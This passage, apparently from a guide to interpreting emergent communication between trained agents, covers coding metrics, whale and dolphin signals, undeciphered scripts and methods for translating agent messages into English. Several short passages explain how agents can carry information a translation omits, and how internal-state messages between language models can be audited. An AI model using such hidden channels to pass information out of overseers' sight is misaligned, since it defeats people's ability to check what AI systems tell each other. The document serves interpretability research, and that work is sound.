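| Blue square | 11 | 10 |

In both codes, the first digit gives the colour. In the plain code the second digit gives the shape. In the matching code the two digits are the same for a circle and different for a square. The six pairs of objects have these distances:

| Pair | Meaning | Plain code | Matching code |
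| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain code's distances equal the meaning distances, so its topographic similarity is 1. For the matching code, the average distance in each column is 4/3. The products of the paired deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Using ranks instead of distances gives the same result, because each column has only two values. A receiver can decode both codes without error.

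Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement rewards a code in which each position is about one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) · Σ [ I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂) ] / H(s)

The sum runs over the L positions of a message. In each term, s is the symbol at that position, I is mutual information, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes with the highest and second-highest mutual information with s. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) ignores order. It applies the same formula to each symbol's count in a message and averages over the vocabulary.

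Adjusted mutual information treats each whole message as a label and asks how well the labels line up with concepts, after a correction for luck:

AMI = (I − E) / (Hmax − E)

I is the mutual information between messages and concepts, E is the value that random pairing would give on average, and Hmax is the larger of the two entropies. The scores for the two codes are:

| | Plain code | Matching code |
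| --- | --- | --- |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.33 |
| Adjusted mutual information, with the four objects as concepts | 1 | 1 |

Adjusted mutual information can't distinguish the codes because it treats each message as a whole. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is higher for the matching code because 01 and 10 contain the same digits but, in the plain code, stand for objects with nothing in common. Positional disentanglement doesn't detect shape in the matching code because the second digit gives no information about shape without the first.

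Topographic similarity doesn't show which kind of structure a code has. Chaabouni and colleagues built two miniature codes that both scored 0.75 on it. One scored 0.79 for positional disentanglement and 0.13 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, while the other scored 0.43 and 1. A low score also doesn't prove that the code is a codebook. In one group of trained protocols, agent pairs that handled more than 98 percent of unfamiliar combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

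One of those protocols used three symbols for two attributes. The receiver got one attribute right 89 percent of the time with only the third symbol intact, and the other right 68 percent of the time with only the second intact. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the corresponding attribute to 100 percent. A translator who looked at each symbol's statistics separately would have dropped the first as filler.

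People also miss structure that the measures miss. Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, scrambled orderly codes by fixed rules. One rule was a running sum, in which each symbol is added to the one before, as in the matching code. Another passed the whole message through a fixed matrix. A standard network took 7 times as long to learn the running-sum code as the plain one and 2.2 times as long to learn the matrix code, but more than 20 times as long to learn random messages, so it was evidently finding a pattern in the scrambled codes. Paid volunteers learned similar codes for coloured shapes and then tried to write the codes for combinations they had not seen. They were right 2 percent of the time with the running sum and 4 percent with the matrix. A third rule moved whole words around, and people were right 70 percent of the time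 when the words were English abbreviations. The measures rated all three codes as poorly structured, including the one that people understood.

### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales exchange codas, bursts of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. Biologists had sorted the codas of one Caribbean clan into 21 types. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (Sharma, Gero and colleagues, 2024) replaces that list with four features, based on an analysis of 8,719 of the clan's codas. Rhythm is the relative spacing of the clicks, and tempo is the coda's overall duration. Gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds have the same rhythm as gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, but a different tempo. Rubato is a gradual lengthening or shortening over successive codas. An ornament is an extra click at the end, which occurs in 4 percent of codas.

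The evidence for rubato comes from comparisons with chance. A whale's successive codas differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 for random pairs of the same type. Whales calling at the same time also matched each other's durations more closely than would be expected from their coda types alone. After an ornament, another whale was more likely to join in or fall silent, a hint that listeners notice the extra click.

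Eighteen rhythms, five tempos, an optional ornament and three kinds of rubato would allow 540 combinations, or about 9 bits per coda, compared with about 4.4 bits for 21 coda types. Only about 143 combinations occur often, and even that count measures how much information a coda could carry rather than what it means. Sharma and colleagues state that they did not study meaning or play sounds to whales.

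The clicks also differ in tone. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) examined 1,214 codas and found that some had one strong resonance below 10 kHz and others had two. They named these a-codas and i-codas, by analogy with human vowels, and said that nobody has established what, if anything, either type refers to.

A category can be stable and still be a by-product that no listener uses. Marine biologist Luke Rendell told Science News, in *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, that the resonance pattern in whale codas could be a recording artefact and that there was no evidence of whales responding to it. His colleague Stephanie King thought it more likely to reflect how aroused the whale was. *How articulate are the whales*, a blogger's reanalysis, tried many other settings for detecting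 resonances, and more than half of them left at least 90 percent of the resonance counts unchanged. The blogger still concluded that the second resonance was an echo inside the whale's head, citing the 22 percent of codas that mix the two kinds of click. Several commenters replied that a whale would have time to adjust between clicks.

In a 2026 follow-up, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues reported that the tone interacts with the traditional coda types. According to the abstract, a-codas are generally longer, i-codas come in a short and a long kind, and a mismatched click at the edge of a coda often matches the neighbouring coda. These regularities are evidence against pure recording noise, but anatomy could also produce some of them.

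Codas also depend on one another. *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026) analysed 1,952 of them and found that the last two codas together predict the next one better than the last coda alone. A computer grouped the codas into categories, and nobody has verified that whales hear these categories as distinct. Much like Kober's sets, these findings give a translator candidate units and rules for how they combine.

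### The Indus dispute and Zipf's law

Some researchers have hoped that statistics could at least settle whether a set of signs is language. The Indus civilization left thousands of inscriptions, about five signs long on average, that nobody can read. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that the inscriptions were not writing. Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, responded by measuring conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next sign once the current one is known. The Indus signs fell within the range of the languages they tested. DNA and proteins were less predictable than those languages, and the programming language Fortran was more predictable.

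Sproat objected in 2010 that two of the non-linguistic comparisons were artificial extremes, one completely random and the other completely rigid. Almost any real symbol system will fall between them. Conditional entropy also can't identify what makes signs predictable. A source that picks A with probability 0.89 and B otherwise, regardless of what came before, has a conditional entropy of 0.5 bits. A source that uses A and B equally often but repeats its last sign with probability 0.89 has the same conditional entropy, although only this second source has a rule about order.

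Rao and colleagues replied the same year that they had offered entropy only as one piece of evidence, not as proof. They argued that it made the linguistic reading more probable when combined with other evidence, such as the regular order of the signs. *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (Sproat, 2014) used a larger set of non-linguistic systems, including totem poles, heraldry and weather icons. None of the published measures reliably separated these from writing. Sproat's own measure, based on how signs repeat, did better and grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. Rao and colleagues are right that evidence can be combined, but a statistical property adds little support for the linguistic reading if non-linguistic systems such as totem poles have it too.

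The same problem affects two laws named after the linguist George Zipf. In human languages, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank, and common words tend to be short (the brevity law). Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, split eight years of humpback song into units wherever one sound poorly predicted the next, and found both patterns. Youngblood (2025), in *Language-like efficiency in whale communication*, found the brevity law in two of the five whale species he could test for it. Beguš and colleagues object that the humpback patterns depend on how a clustering program sorts the sounds, and that the song probably serves mating or cooperation between males.

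Obeying both laws proves little, because George Miller showed in 1957 that random typing obeys them too. If 26 letters and a space bar are all equally likely to be pressed, any given one-letter word is 27 times as common as any given two-letter word, and there are 26 times as many two-letter words. A word's frequency is therefore almost exactly inversely proportional to its rank. Arnon and colleagues did not claim that humpback song has word-like meanings. Failing the laws also proves little, since Boldt and Mortensen note that agents under no pressure to be brief don't develop efficient codes, even though their messages work.

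### A rule for using the statistics

You can use statistics to refute a translation that ignores the units. If 1 never occurs without 2, the messages don't support a dictionary that gives each its own meaning. If a translator turns K and M into four different descriptions, one for each object, at least two of the distinctions can't come from the messages. You can also use statistics to find candidate meanings. Units that replace each other may be values of one attribute, and if red objects are much more common than blue ones, the more common message is a good first guess for "red".

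These statistics can't confirm a meaning. If red and blue were swapped throughout the running example, the sender would use K mostly for blue objects, and "probably red" would be the wrong translation of K. Every frequency, entropy and sequence in the recorded messages would stay the same, so no calculation on the messages alone could detect the swap, however many messages the investigator collected.

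## Choose a translation method

Message statistics can't confirm what a message means, so a translation method has to get meanings from another source. That source can be a log of what the sender saw, English descriptions of similar scenes, or the agents' training, if the investigator controls it. The choice of source largely determines which mistakes to expect.

### Matching symbols to known concepts

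The simplest translation is a dictionary. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) builds one for agents that play a referential game with several targets at once. In each round, a rule such as "red triangle" determines which objects are targets, and the receiver must sort targets from distractors using the sender's message. The experimenters know the rule behind every message, so they can count how often each symbol occurs in messages about "red", "triangle" and so on.

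A program then pairs symbols with concepts. It may use each symbol and each concept only once, and it chooses the set of pairs with the highest total count. (A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds this set without trying every possibility.) In the running example, 100 typical messages would give these counts:

| | Red | Blue | Circle | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
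| M | 5 | 45 | 25 | 25 |

There are 12 ways to give K and M different concepts. Translating K as "red" and M as "circle" gives a total of 70, and translating K as "blue" and M as "red" gives 10. The best choice is K as "red" and M as "blue", with a total of 90. To get a score between 0 and 1, Carmeli and colleagues divide this total by a sum over all messages, in which each message counts as its number of symbols or its number of concepts, whichever is larger. Here each message has one symbol and two concepts, so the score is 90/200 = 0.45. The score is low because the protocol has no symbols for shapes.

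The dictionary is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the counts of five. K goes with a blue object one time in ten, yet its entry reads "red" rather than "probably red". An investigator can keep this information without extra work by publishing the counts beside the dictionary.

Codes whose symbols work together cause more trouble. In the matching code from the previous section, a red circle is 00, a red square 01, a blue circle 11 and a blue square 10. If we treat a digit in first place and the same digit in second place as different words, 100 messages give:

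| | Red | Blue | Circle | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 in first place | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 in first place | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 in second place | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 in second place | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The first-place digits correctly become "red" and "blue". The second-place digits get "circle" and "square", in either order, because those are the only two left. Half the time, both of these entries are wrong. The score is still 150/200 = 0.75, higher than any that Carmeli and colleagues report for a real protocol.

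Their scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.73. The highest came from a world with 50 concepts, where the agents used 50 symbols and each rule named a single concept. When rules combined four concepts, the same kind of agents scored 0.23, although the receiver still classified 77 percent of the objects correctly. In another game, the sender used 11 symbols for 17 concepts, and the program could pair only 10 of them. The method breaks down each shortfall into symbols used for several concepts, symbols without a concept, and concepts without a symbol. This helps with diagnosis, but the counts don't distinguish a symbol whose meaning depends on its neighbour from one that the sender uses inconsistently.

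An investigator can also label whole messages. Levy and colleagues did this for pictures that showed only one kind of object, giving each message the label that most often went with it. For 67 percent of the messages, one broad group, such as animals, accounted for more than half of the pictures. It accounted for more than 90 percent of the pictures for only 23 percent of the messages, so most labels would need to be qualified.

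Matching also can't find a concept that isn't on the list. If a symbol tracks the camera angle and the list contains only objects, the program will pair the symbol with whichever object happens to appear at that angle. The belief-matching dictionary of Andreas and colleagues keeps the probabilities that matching discards, but it needs messages from people who have played the same game.

### Training on captions

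A dictionary of single symbols also ignores their order, which can matter. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained language models on protocol messages before training them on Romanian. The models predicted Romanian text slightly worse if the symbols in each message had been shuffled before training. To translate whole messages, Yao and colleagues showed a trained sender photographs that people had captioned, and paired each message with the photograph's caption. They then trained a standard translation network on these pairs, as if each pair were the same sentence in two languages.

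This is easy to do wherever captions exist, but it assumes that the two texts mean the same thing. If we paired K with 100 captions in the running example, 45 would read "a red circle", 45 "a red square", 5 "a blue circle" and 5 "a blue square". None would read "probably red". A network that writes the most likely caption would therefore choose one of the first two and add a shape that the message does not convey. More data would not help, because the network would be predicting the captions correctly.

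Yao and colleagues used translation to rate protocols rather than to read messages. They trained the network for only two passes through 50,000 pairs, so that a protocol closer to English would have an advantage. They then measured the overlap between its output and the real captions for 200 snapshots of agents at various stages of training. The overlap predicted how useful each protocol was as training material for a language model, with a correlation of 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The correlations were somewhat lower for success in the game (0.67 and 0.74) and close to zero for topographic similarity (0.03 and 0.003). A high overlap is thus evidence that a protocol has something in common with human language, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence the network produces is accurate.

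### Translation without paired examples

Levy and colleagues avoided pairs, partly because they thought pairing could bias the translation. They used unsupervised machine translation, which needs a large collection of messages and a large collection of English sentences, but no information about which sentence matches which message.

Their agents played with about 117,000 photographs, each of which has five English captions that the agents never saw. The sender described one photograph in six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver had to find it among ten. The experimenters varied the nine distractors to make four games. If the target was a giraffe, for example:

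- In the Random game, the distractors could be any photographs, such as one of a fire hydrant.
- In the Inter-category game, each distractor came from a different category, none of them giraffes, though a photograph could contain several things and so overlap with the target.
- In the Supercategory game, they came from the same broad group, such as cows and other animals.
- In the Category game, they were all other photographs of giraffes.

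The translator was a single neural network that Levy and colleagues trained in three steps:

1. Pre-training. The network learned from a large body of English text which words tend to go together.
2. Fine-tuning. It continued with the agents' messages and the English captions, so that it represented both in the same internal space.
3. Denoising and back-translation. For denoising, the program shuffled, dropped or blanked out some of the words in a text, and the network learned to restore the original. For back-translation, the network turned a message into English, badly at first, and then learned to recover the real message from that English. It did the same with real captions, turning them into symbols and back.

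Back-translation always trains the network to turn machine-made text into genuine text. The network therefore learns to write real captions from the start, so its output soon reads well. However, the procedure never checks a message against a photograph. The network can only use similarities in how the two collections are built, such as common messages corresponding to common scenes. If K and M were equally frequent, and red and blue objects were too, training would not favour the right translation over the reverse.

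Levy and colleagues scored the results mainly with BLEU and CLIP score. BLEU, a standard measure from machine translation, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference. They used the five captions as references and took the best match. CLIP score uses a separate model to measure how well a text fits a picture. As a baseline, they trained the same translator on messages from agents that had never learned the game.

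| | Receiver correct, out of ten candidates | BLEU | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random game | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions into English | | 5.65 | |
| Real English captions | | | 0.29 |

The BLEU scores are far above the baseline, but the baseline is easy to beat. By the paper's measure of novelty, none of the word sequences in the baseline output occurred in the training captions, so it can hardly have read like captions. Part of the gap must exist because the trained agents' translator writes normal English. A more demanding baseline would use fluent captions that belong to other pictures.

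The gains in CLIP score are more modest. The translations close 18 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained agents and real captions, and the standard errors, about 0.02, are nearly as large as the smallest gain.

The Chinese test was meant to show what the system can do with a real language. Levy and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 Chinese captions without telling it which English captions matched, and it scored slightly lower than it did on the protocols. They say that this strengthens their confidence in the method. It can also be read the other way. Anyone who knows Chinese can see what a BLEU score of about 6 allows: the system translated a caption about two zebras strolling on a grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." This is good English with the right kind of scene and the wrong animal. In a protocol, nobody would be able to spot the mistake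 by reading the original. (The comparison is not exact, since the system had fewer Chinese captions than agent messages to learn from.)

Translations of the protocols contain similar errors. A table with a laptop and a second monitor became "A table with a laptop and a mouse." Levy and colleagues think the network adds such details to reach the usual length of a caption. Two other messages differ in only one symbol, but 3, 43, 43, 42, 42, 42 became "A skateboarder is jumping in the air on a ramp" and 3, 58, 43, 42, 42, 42 became "A person in a blue shirt is holding a cell phone." The man's shirt was black. Unless that one symbol conveys the phone, the shirt and its colour, the network has learned each message as a codebook entry and filled in the details itself. These are some of the best results, because Levy and colleagues picked their printed examples from the thousand translations with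 the highest BLEU scores.

Other findings fit the codebook explanation. At least 93 percent of the test messages had already occurred in training, so new pictures seldom produced new messages. Across protocols, translation scores rose with adjusted mutual information, which treats each message as a whole, and fell as the two disentanglement measures rose. Those measures are higher when each symbol has its own meaning.

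The network can also translate captions into the protocol. BLEU scores are much higher in that direction, reaching 39 in the Category game compared with 15 in the Supercategory game, but the two directions are not comparable because overlap is easy to achieve in a repetitive code. Agents in the Category game used the fewest symbols, and one printed message from that game is little more than the symbol 53 repeated.

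Translation quality for a given picture was almost uncorrelated between training runs. Levy and colleagues attribute this to differences between the protocols, but each protocol also had its own separately trained translator, so chance differences between the translators could have the same effect. Training two translators on one protocol would show how much of the disagreement comes from the translators.

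Two features of the experiment probably made translation easier than it would be elsewhere. Both agents used the same image-processing network, which had already learned human categories from labelled photographs. Levy and colleagues also tried many message lengths and vocabularies and kept those with the best results.

### Why a caption is an imperfect reference

BLEU measures how closely a translation resembles a caption. It is not a good test here because the sender's reward depends only on whether the receiver finds the right picture.

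A message usually says less than a caption. Guo et al. (2022), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-Off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, found that agents send fewer different messages than there are inputs. One message then stands for many pictures, and an accurate translation should be vaguer than the caption of any one of them. Scores based on captions penalize that vagueness. We can see this by scoring two translations of K by the share of their words that appear in the caption:

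| Caption | How often it goes with K | "a red circle" | "a red object" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a red circle | 45% | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| a red square | 45% | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| a blue circle | 5% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a blue square | 5% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.63 |

"A red circle" scores much higher than "a red object", although the shape is made up. If "a red object" induces the same belief as "red", the belief criterion ranks it above "a red circle". A network trained to do well on captions learns to add shapes that the original message doesn't specify.

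A message can also contain information that captions leave out. In the Category game, all ten pictures show the same kind of object, so "a giraffe standing in a field" may fit all of them. Levy and colleagues suspect that their agents relied on features such as angle, background and object size. If so, an accurate translation might read "large, seen from the left, dark background" and score close to zero.

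Using five captions instead of one allows for different wordings of the same content, but it doesn't solve either problem, because all five writers were describing the picture. The scores can still show that some information about the pictures survived, if translations resemble the captions of their own pictures more than those of other pictures. But they can't show which words in a translation came from the message.

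### Training agents to stay readable

An investigator who controls the agents' training can try to prevent the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2016 by adding a second task to the referential game, in which the sender had to give pictured objects their usual English names. Many of the sender's symbols then corresponded directly to names. To test whether people could understand the symbols, they put human participants in the receiver's place and showed them the two pictures and the name matching the sender's symbol.

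A less direct approach is to give the agents the pressures that seem to have shaped human languages, without giving them any English. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, tested this approach, and Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, describe it in full. Training maximizes

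λ_U · E[U] − λ_I · E[KL(b ‖ b̂)] − λ_C · I(b; w)

U is the task reward, b is the sender's belief about the situation, and b̂ is the belief a listener can reconstruct from the signal w. The divergence between the two beliefs, which Andreas and colleagues also use for translations, shrinks as the signal becomes more informative. I(b; w), the number of bits the signal conveys about b, measures the protocol's complexity. The three λs weight the parts.

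Tucker and colleagues explain the difference between reward and informativeness with a passenger who has two words for guiding an inattentive driver. If only the task matters, the best code has one word for "straight enough" and one for "veering". If informativeness matters, the two words split the possible angles in half, like "left" and "right", and are still useful for other tasks. The penalty on complexity stops the agents from inventing a separate signal for every angle.

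Each signal is also a point in a continuous space, and signals for similar things tend to be close together. English word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other, have much the same property. Tucker and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map between the two spaces, using photographs that people had named. They tested the map by converting a name someone had given a photograph into a protocol signal and having the trained receiver use it to choose between two photographs.

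The receiver's accuracy rose as the protocol became more informative, then levelled off once the protocol was about as informative as the English names. A second measure, which compared distances between pictures in the two spaces, peaked at the same point and then fell. So a protocol that makes finer distinctions than English is no easier to translate and may be harder.

This is good evidence that training can bring a protocol's concepts closer to those of English. It is weaker evidence that people could read the protocol, because the test goes from English to the agents and no person has to understand a message. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), human participants learned to understand signals of a related kind faster and better than arbitrary symbols.

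Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, bring English in from the start. Language models first play the team task through a text interface, and the experimenters record what they observe, do and write to each other. They then train smaller agents on the same task. Whenever an agent's observation and action match a recorded case, training adds a penalty of

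1 − cos(c, r)

Here c is the vector the agent sends, r is the vector that represents the language model's sentence, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. To translate a message, the program finds the sentence whose vector is closest to c. Li and colleagues report that agents trained with the penalty performed as well as agents trained without it and learned to communicate sooner.

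The English sentence only approximates the vector. If the cosine is 0.95, the part of the vector at right angles to the sentence's embedding has √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 of the vector's length. The agents can use that part for information that helps the team, and the reward gives them an incentive to do so. The translation would be the same with or without that information, and it would be fluent even if the vector were far from every sentence. Each agent also acts on the average of the whole team's vectors, so a translation of one agent's message does not describe exactly what its teammates receive.

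Two more recent systems take a similar approach. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) train agents to write and interpret descriptions of what they observe, and report that these agents outperform ones that invent their own protocol. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) compress messages into discrete symbols and use data from a language model to align the symbols with human concepts.

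Readable messages still need checking. A sender trained to use "dog" for dogs may start using it for wolves, or for anything brown, if that helps the receiver pick them out, and the message won't show the change. The word's English meaning is a well-founded first guess at what it means in the game.

### Vectors passed between language models

Messages that language models send each other as internal states are harder to translate, partly because they are large. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) transforms one model's key-value cache, its store of intermediate results, and merges it with another's. It reports higher accuracy and better efficiency than exchanging text. Suppose a model has 28 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for each of 8 attention heads (units that look up earlier text). The model then stores 28 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 57,344 numbers for every word or word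 fragment it has read. Naming one fragment from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 17 bits. The receiver may use very little of the cache, but you can't tell which part from the cache's size or the gain in accuracy.

The text that the sender was reading has the same fault as a caption when used as a translation, even though it is fluent and already in the log. It only shows what the sender had in front of it. The cache may also contain conclusions that the sender drew from the text, and the receiver may ignore most of the rest.

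Asking limited questions is safer. Wang and colleagues' auditing system does this by reading only a fixed list of facts, and their test with swapped messages gives it a known error rate for that kind of tampering. The system can get a listed fact wrong, but it can't invent details outside the list or report real ones that the list omits. Natural language autoencoders can describe a state in free text, which covers more but gives the describing model more room to invent.

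Before translating, the investigator should swap messages between unrelated tasks, as Wu and colleagues did. If the receiver does equally well with a message from an unrelated task, there is little point in translating the messages.

### Which method to use

Concept matching is the method to try first for a small protocol with a good log. It takes little effort, and most of its failures are visible in the table of counts. Captions are useful for natural scenes that no short list of concepts can cover, as long as the investigator treats every detail in the output as a guess.

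Unsupervised translation suits messages that nobody can link to situations, such as an old archive or, perhaps one day, whale recordings. With agents, the investigator can usually log what the sender saw, and that information is worth using. One good reason to withhold it from the translator is to save it for testing. Training for readability is worthwhile whenever the investigator controls the agents, but it can't help with a protocol that already exists.

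| Method | Data needed | Assumptions about English brought in | Check most needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept matching | A log of situations, described with a fixed list of concepts | Each symbol has one English concept | Predict the messages for new combinations of concepts |
| Belief matching | Messages from agents and from people in the same game | Some phrase on the list induces nearly the same belief | Have people guess the sender's situation from the translation |
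| Training on captions | Messages paired with captions of the same pictures | The sender conveys what caption writers mention | Change or shuffle the messages and see which details in the English change |
| Unsupervised translation | Many messages, and many English sentences about similar scenes | Messages and sentences have similar patterns | Compare translations with messages whose meaning is known |
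| Training with limits on information | Control of the training, and some pictures that people have named | A linear map connects the signals to English word vectors | Have people use translated messages from the agents |
| Training on language models' messages | Control of the training, and records of language models doing the task | Agents mean what a language model would write in the same situation | Look for information in the vector that the nearest sentence omits |
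| Reading facts from internal states | Access to the states, and examples where the facts are known | The listed facts cover what matters | Swap messages and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes |

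## Check the translation against messages whose meaning is known

The investigator already knows what an anchor means, so if its English translation contradicts that meaning, the translation is wrong at that point, however well it reads. Agreement is harder to interpret because it counts for little if the translator used the same anchor to work out the meaning, or if the investigator has misunderstood the anchor.

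### Royal names on the Rosetta Stone

The Rosetta Stone carries a priests' decree of 196 BC in hieroglyphs, in demotic (the everyday Egyptian script of the time) and in Greek. Scholars could read the Greek, which ends with an order to carve the decree in all three scripts, so they had good grounds for treating the versions as equivalent. But the versions correspond only as whole texts, and nobody knew which sign went with which Greek word. The French scholar Jean-François Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphic signs against 486 Greek words, too many for each sign to stand for a word.

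Names offered a way in, because a name sounds much the same in two languages. Scholars already suspected that the oval rings around some groups of signs marked the names of kings or gods. The only king's name in the stone's surviving hieroglyphs is Ptolemy, and the English scholar Thomas Young matched the signs in its ring to sounds. One name can't check itself, though, since anyone can assign its sounds to whatever signs are there. The check came from an obelisk at Philae, which has a Greek inscription naming both Ptolemy and Cleopatra. Written by sound, the two names run as follows:

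| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ptolemy | p | t | o | l | m | y | s | | |
| Cleopatra | k | l | e | o | p | a | t | r | a |

If the values from Ptolemy's ring were right, the second, fourth and fifth signs in Cleopatra's had to be the ones for l, o and p, and her sixth and ninth signs had to match each other. Both predictions held. But her seventh sign, which should have been Ptolemy's t, was different. Champollion concluded that Egyptian had two signs for t. Later names supported him, but someone with a wrong decipherment could have explained away a failure the same way.

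These anchors were all foreign names from one period, so they could not refute Young's belief that Egyptians used signs for sounds only when writing foreign words. In September 1822 Champollion looked at rings from much older temples. One contained a picture of the sun, an unknown sign and two signs that he read as s. In Coptic, the last form of Egyptian, the sun is *re*. The unknown sign also occurred on the Rosetta Stone, in a group corresponding to the Greek for "birthday", and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*. The name in the ring was therefore Ramesses, an Egyptian name written partly by sound centuries before the Ptolemies.

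### A second bilingual text

By the 1850s scholars were translating whole Egyptian texts. They used Champollion's system, which the Prussian scholar Karl Richard Lepsius had corrected in 1837 by pointing out that many signs stood for two or three sounds rather than one. Scholars couldn't test this system fairly on the Rosetta Stone because Champollion had used the stone to help build it.

In 1866 Lepsius found another decree in the same three scripts at Tanis. Priests had issued it at Canopus in 238 BC. Its hieroglyphic text was complete, whereas the Rosetta Stone has only the last 14 lines of its hieroglyphic text, all damaged. Scholars could now read a long Egyptian text using rules already in print and compare the result with Greek that had not been used to make those rules. The two agreed, which strongly supported the system.

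The test was not blind. Lepsius could read the Greek as soon as he found the stone, and a translator who knows the answer tends to interpret doubtful words to match it. The published sign values limited how far anyone could do this without other scholars noticing. The decree is very similar in kind to the one on the Rosetta Stone, so it was a better test of formal priestly language than of private letters, for example.

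### Landa's "alphabet"

Diego de Landa, a Spanish friar, wrote an account of the Maya around 1566. With two Maya informants, he compiled an "alphabet" that put Maya signs beside Spanish letters. After its publication in 1864, scholars who used it as an alphabet got nonsense, and many dismissed it.

In 1952 the Soviet epigrapher Yuri Knorozov proposed that Landa's informants had answered a different question from the one he thought he was asking. Maya signs for sounds stand for syllables, so there was no sign for the letter b. When Landa said its Spanish name, "be", his informants wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. A sample of writing that Landa preserved turned out to read *ma in kati*, "I do not want to".

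Knorozov could check his idea in Maya books, where signs often stand above pictures of the things they name. Two signs stood above a picture of a turkey, and the first was Landa's *cu*, pronounced "ku". A Maya word for turkey is *kutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*, with its vowel silent. The *tzu* sign also appeared above a picture of a dog, followed by one of Landa's signs for l. This gave *tzu-lu*, and *tzul* is a Maya word for dog. As with Ptolemy and Cleopatra, the reading of one word had predicted the sound of a sign in another.

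The informants' answers were good evidence once somebody understood what the informants were answering. An investigator who asks a language-model agent for "the code for red" could misread the answer in the same way, because the agent might give its code for requesting a red object or invent a code just to answer the question. Recording when the agent uses each code is safer.

### Whistles from known dolphins

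Animal researchers have no informants, so they make anchors by establishing which animal produced a sound and what was happening at the time. Identifying the caller is hard with dolphins, because they give no reliable visible sign when they whistle under water. To identify the caller, researchers in Sarasota Bay, Florida, attach an underwater microphone to each wild dolphin's forehead when they briefly catch it for a health check. *The Sarasota Dolphin Whistle Database* (2022) describes 926 recording sessions with 293 dolphins, most of known age, sex and maternal family. The team recorded 85 of these dolphins over a decade or more, and one over 43 years.

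A dolphin separated from its companions mostly repeats one whistle, its signature whistle, which works somewhat like a name. The researchers treat the whistle type an animal produces most often in a session as its signature, if they have at least ten examples. In recordings of 110 dolphins, they classified 34,029 of 39,840 clear whistles (85 percent) as signatures. Of the 293 dolphins, 269 have an assigned signature. The other 24 whistled too little for the researchers to assign one.

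This rule could give a dolphin a signature even if its whistles identified nobody, because some type is always the most common. Researchers get better evidence when they record the animal in another year and find the same distinctive whistle. *How dolphins communicate* (Sayigh, 2026) adds that known dolphins produce the same signatures when swimming freely. By 2026, the collection covered 324 animals.

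The labelling process can weaken such confirmation. *One researcher, 15,000 whistles*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes a research assistant who checks each new whistle against field notes and the dolphin's earlier recordings before classifying it. This is sensible for building a catalogue, but it makes each new label depend partly on the old ones. For a test, someone should sort the whistles without knowing which dolphin made them.

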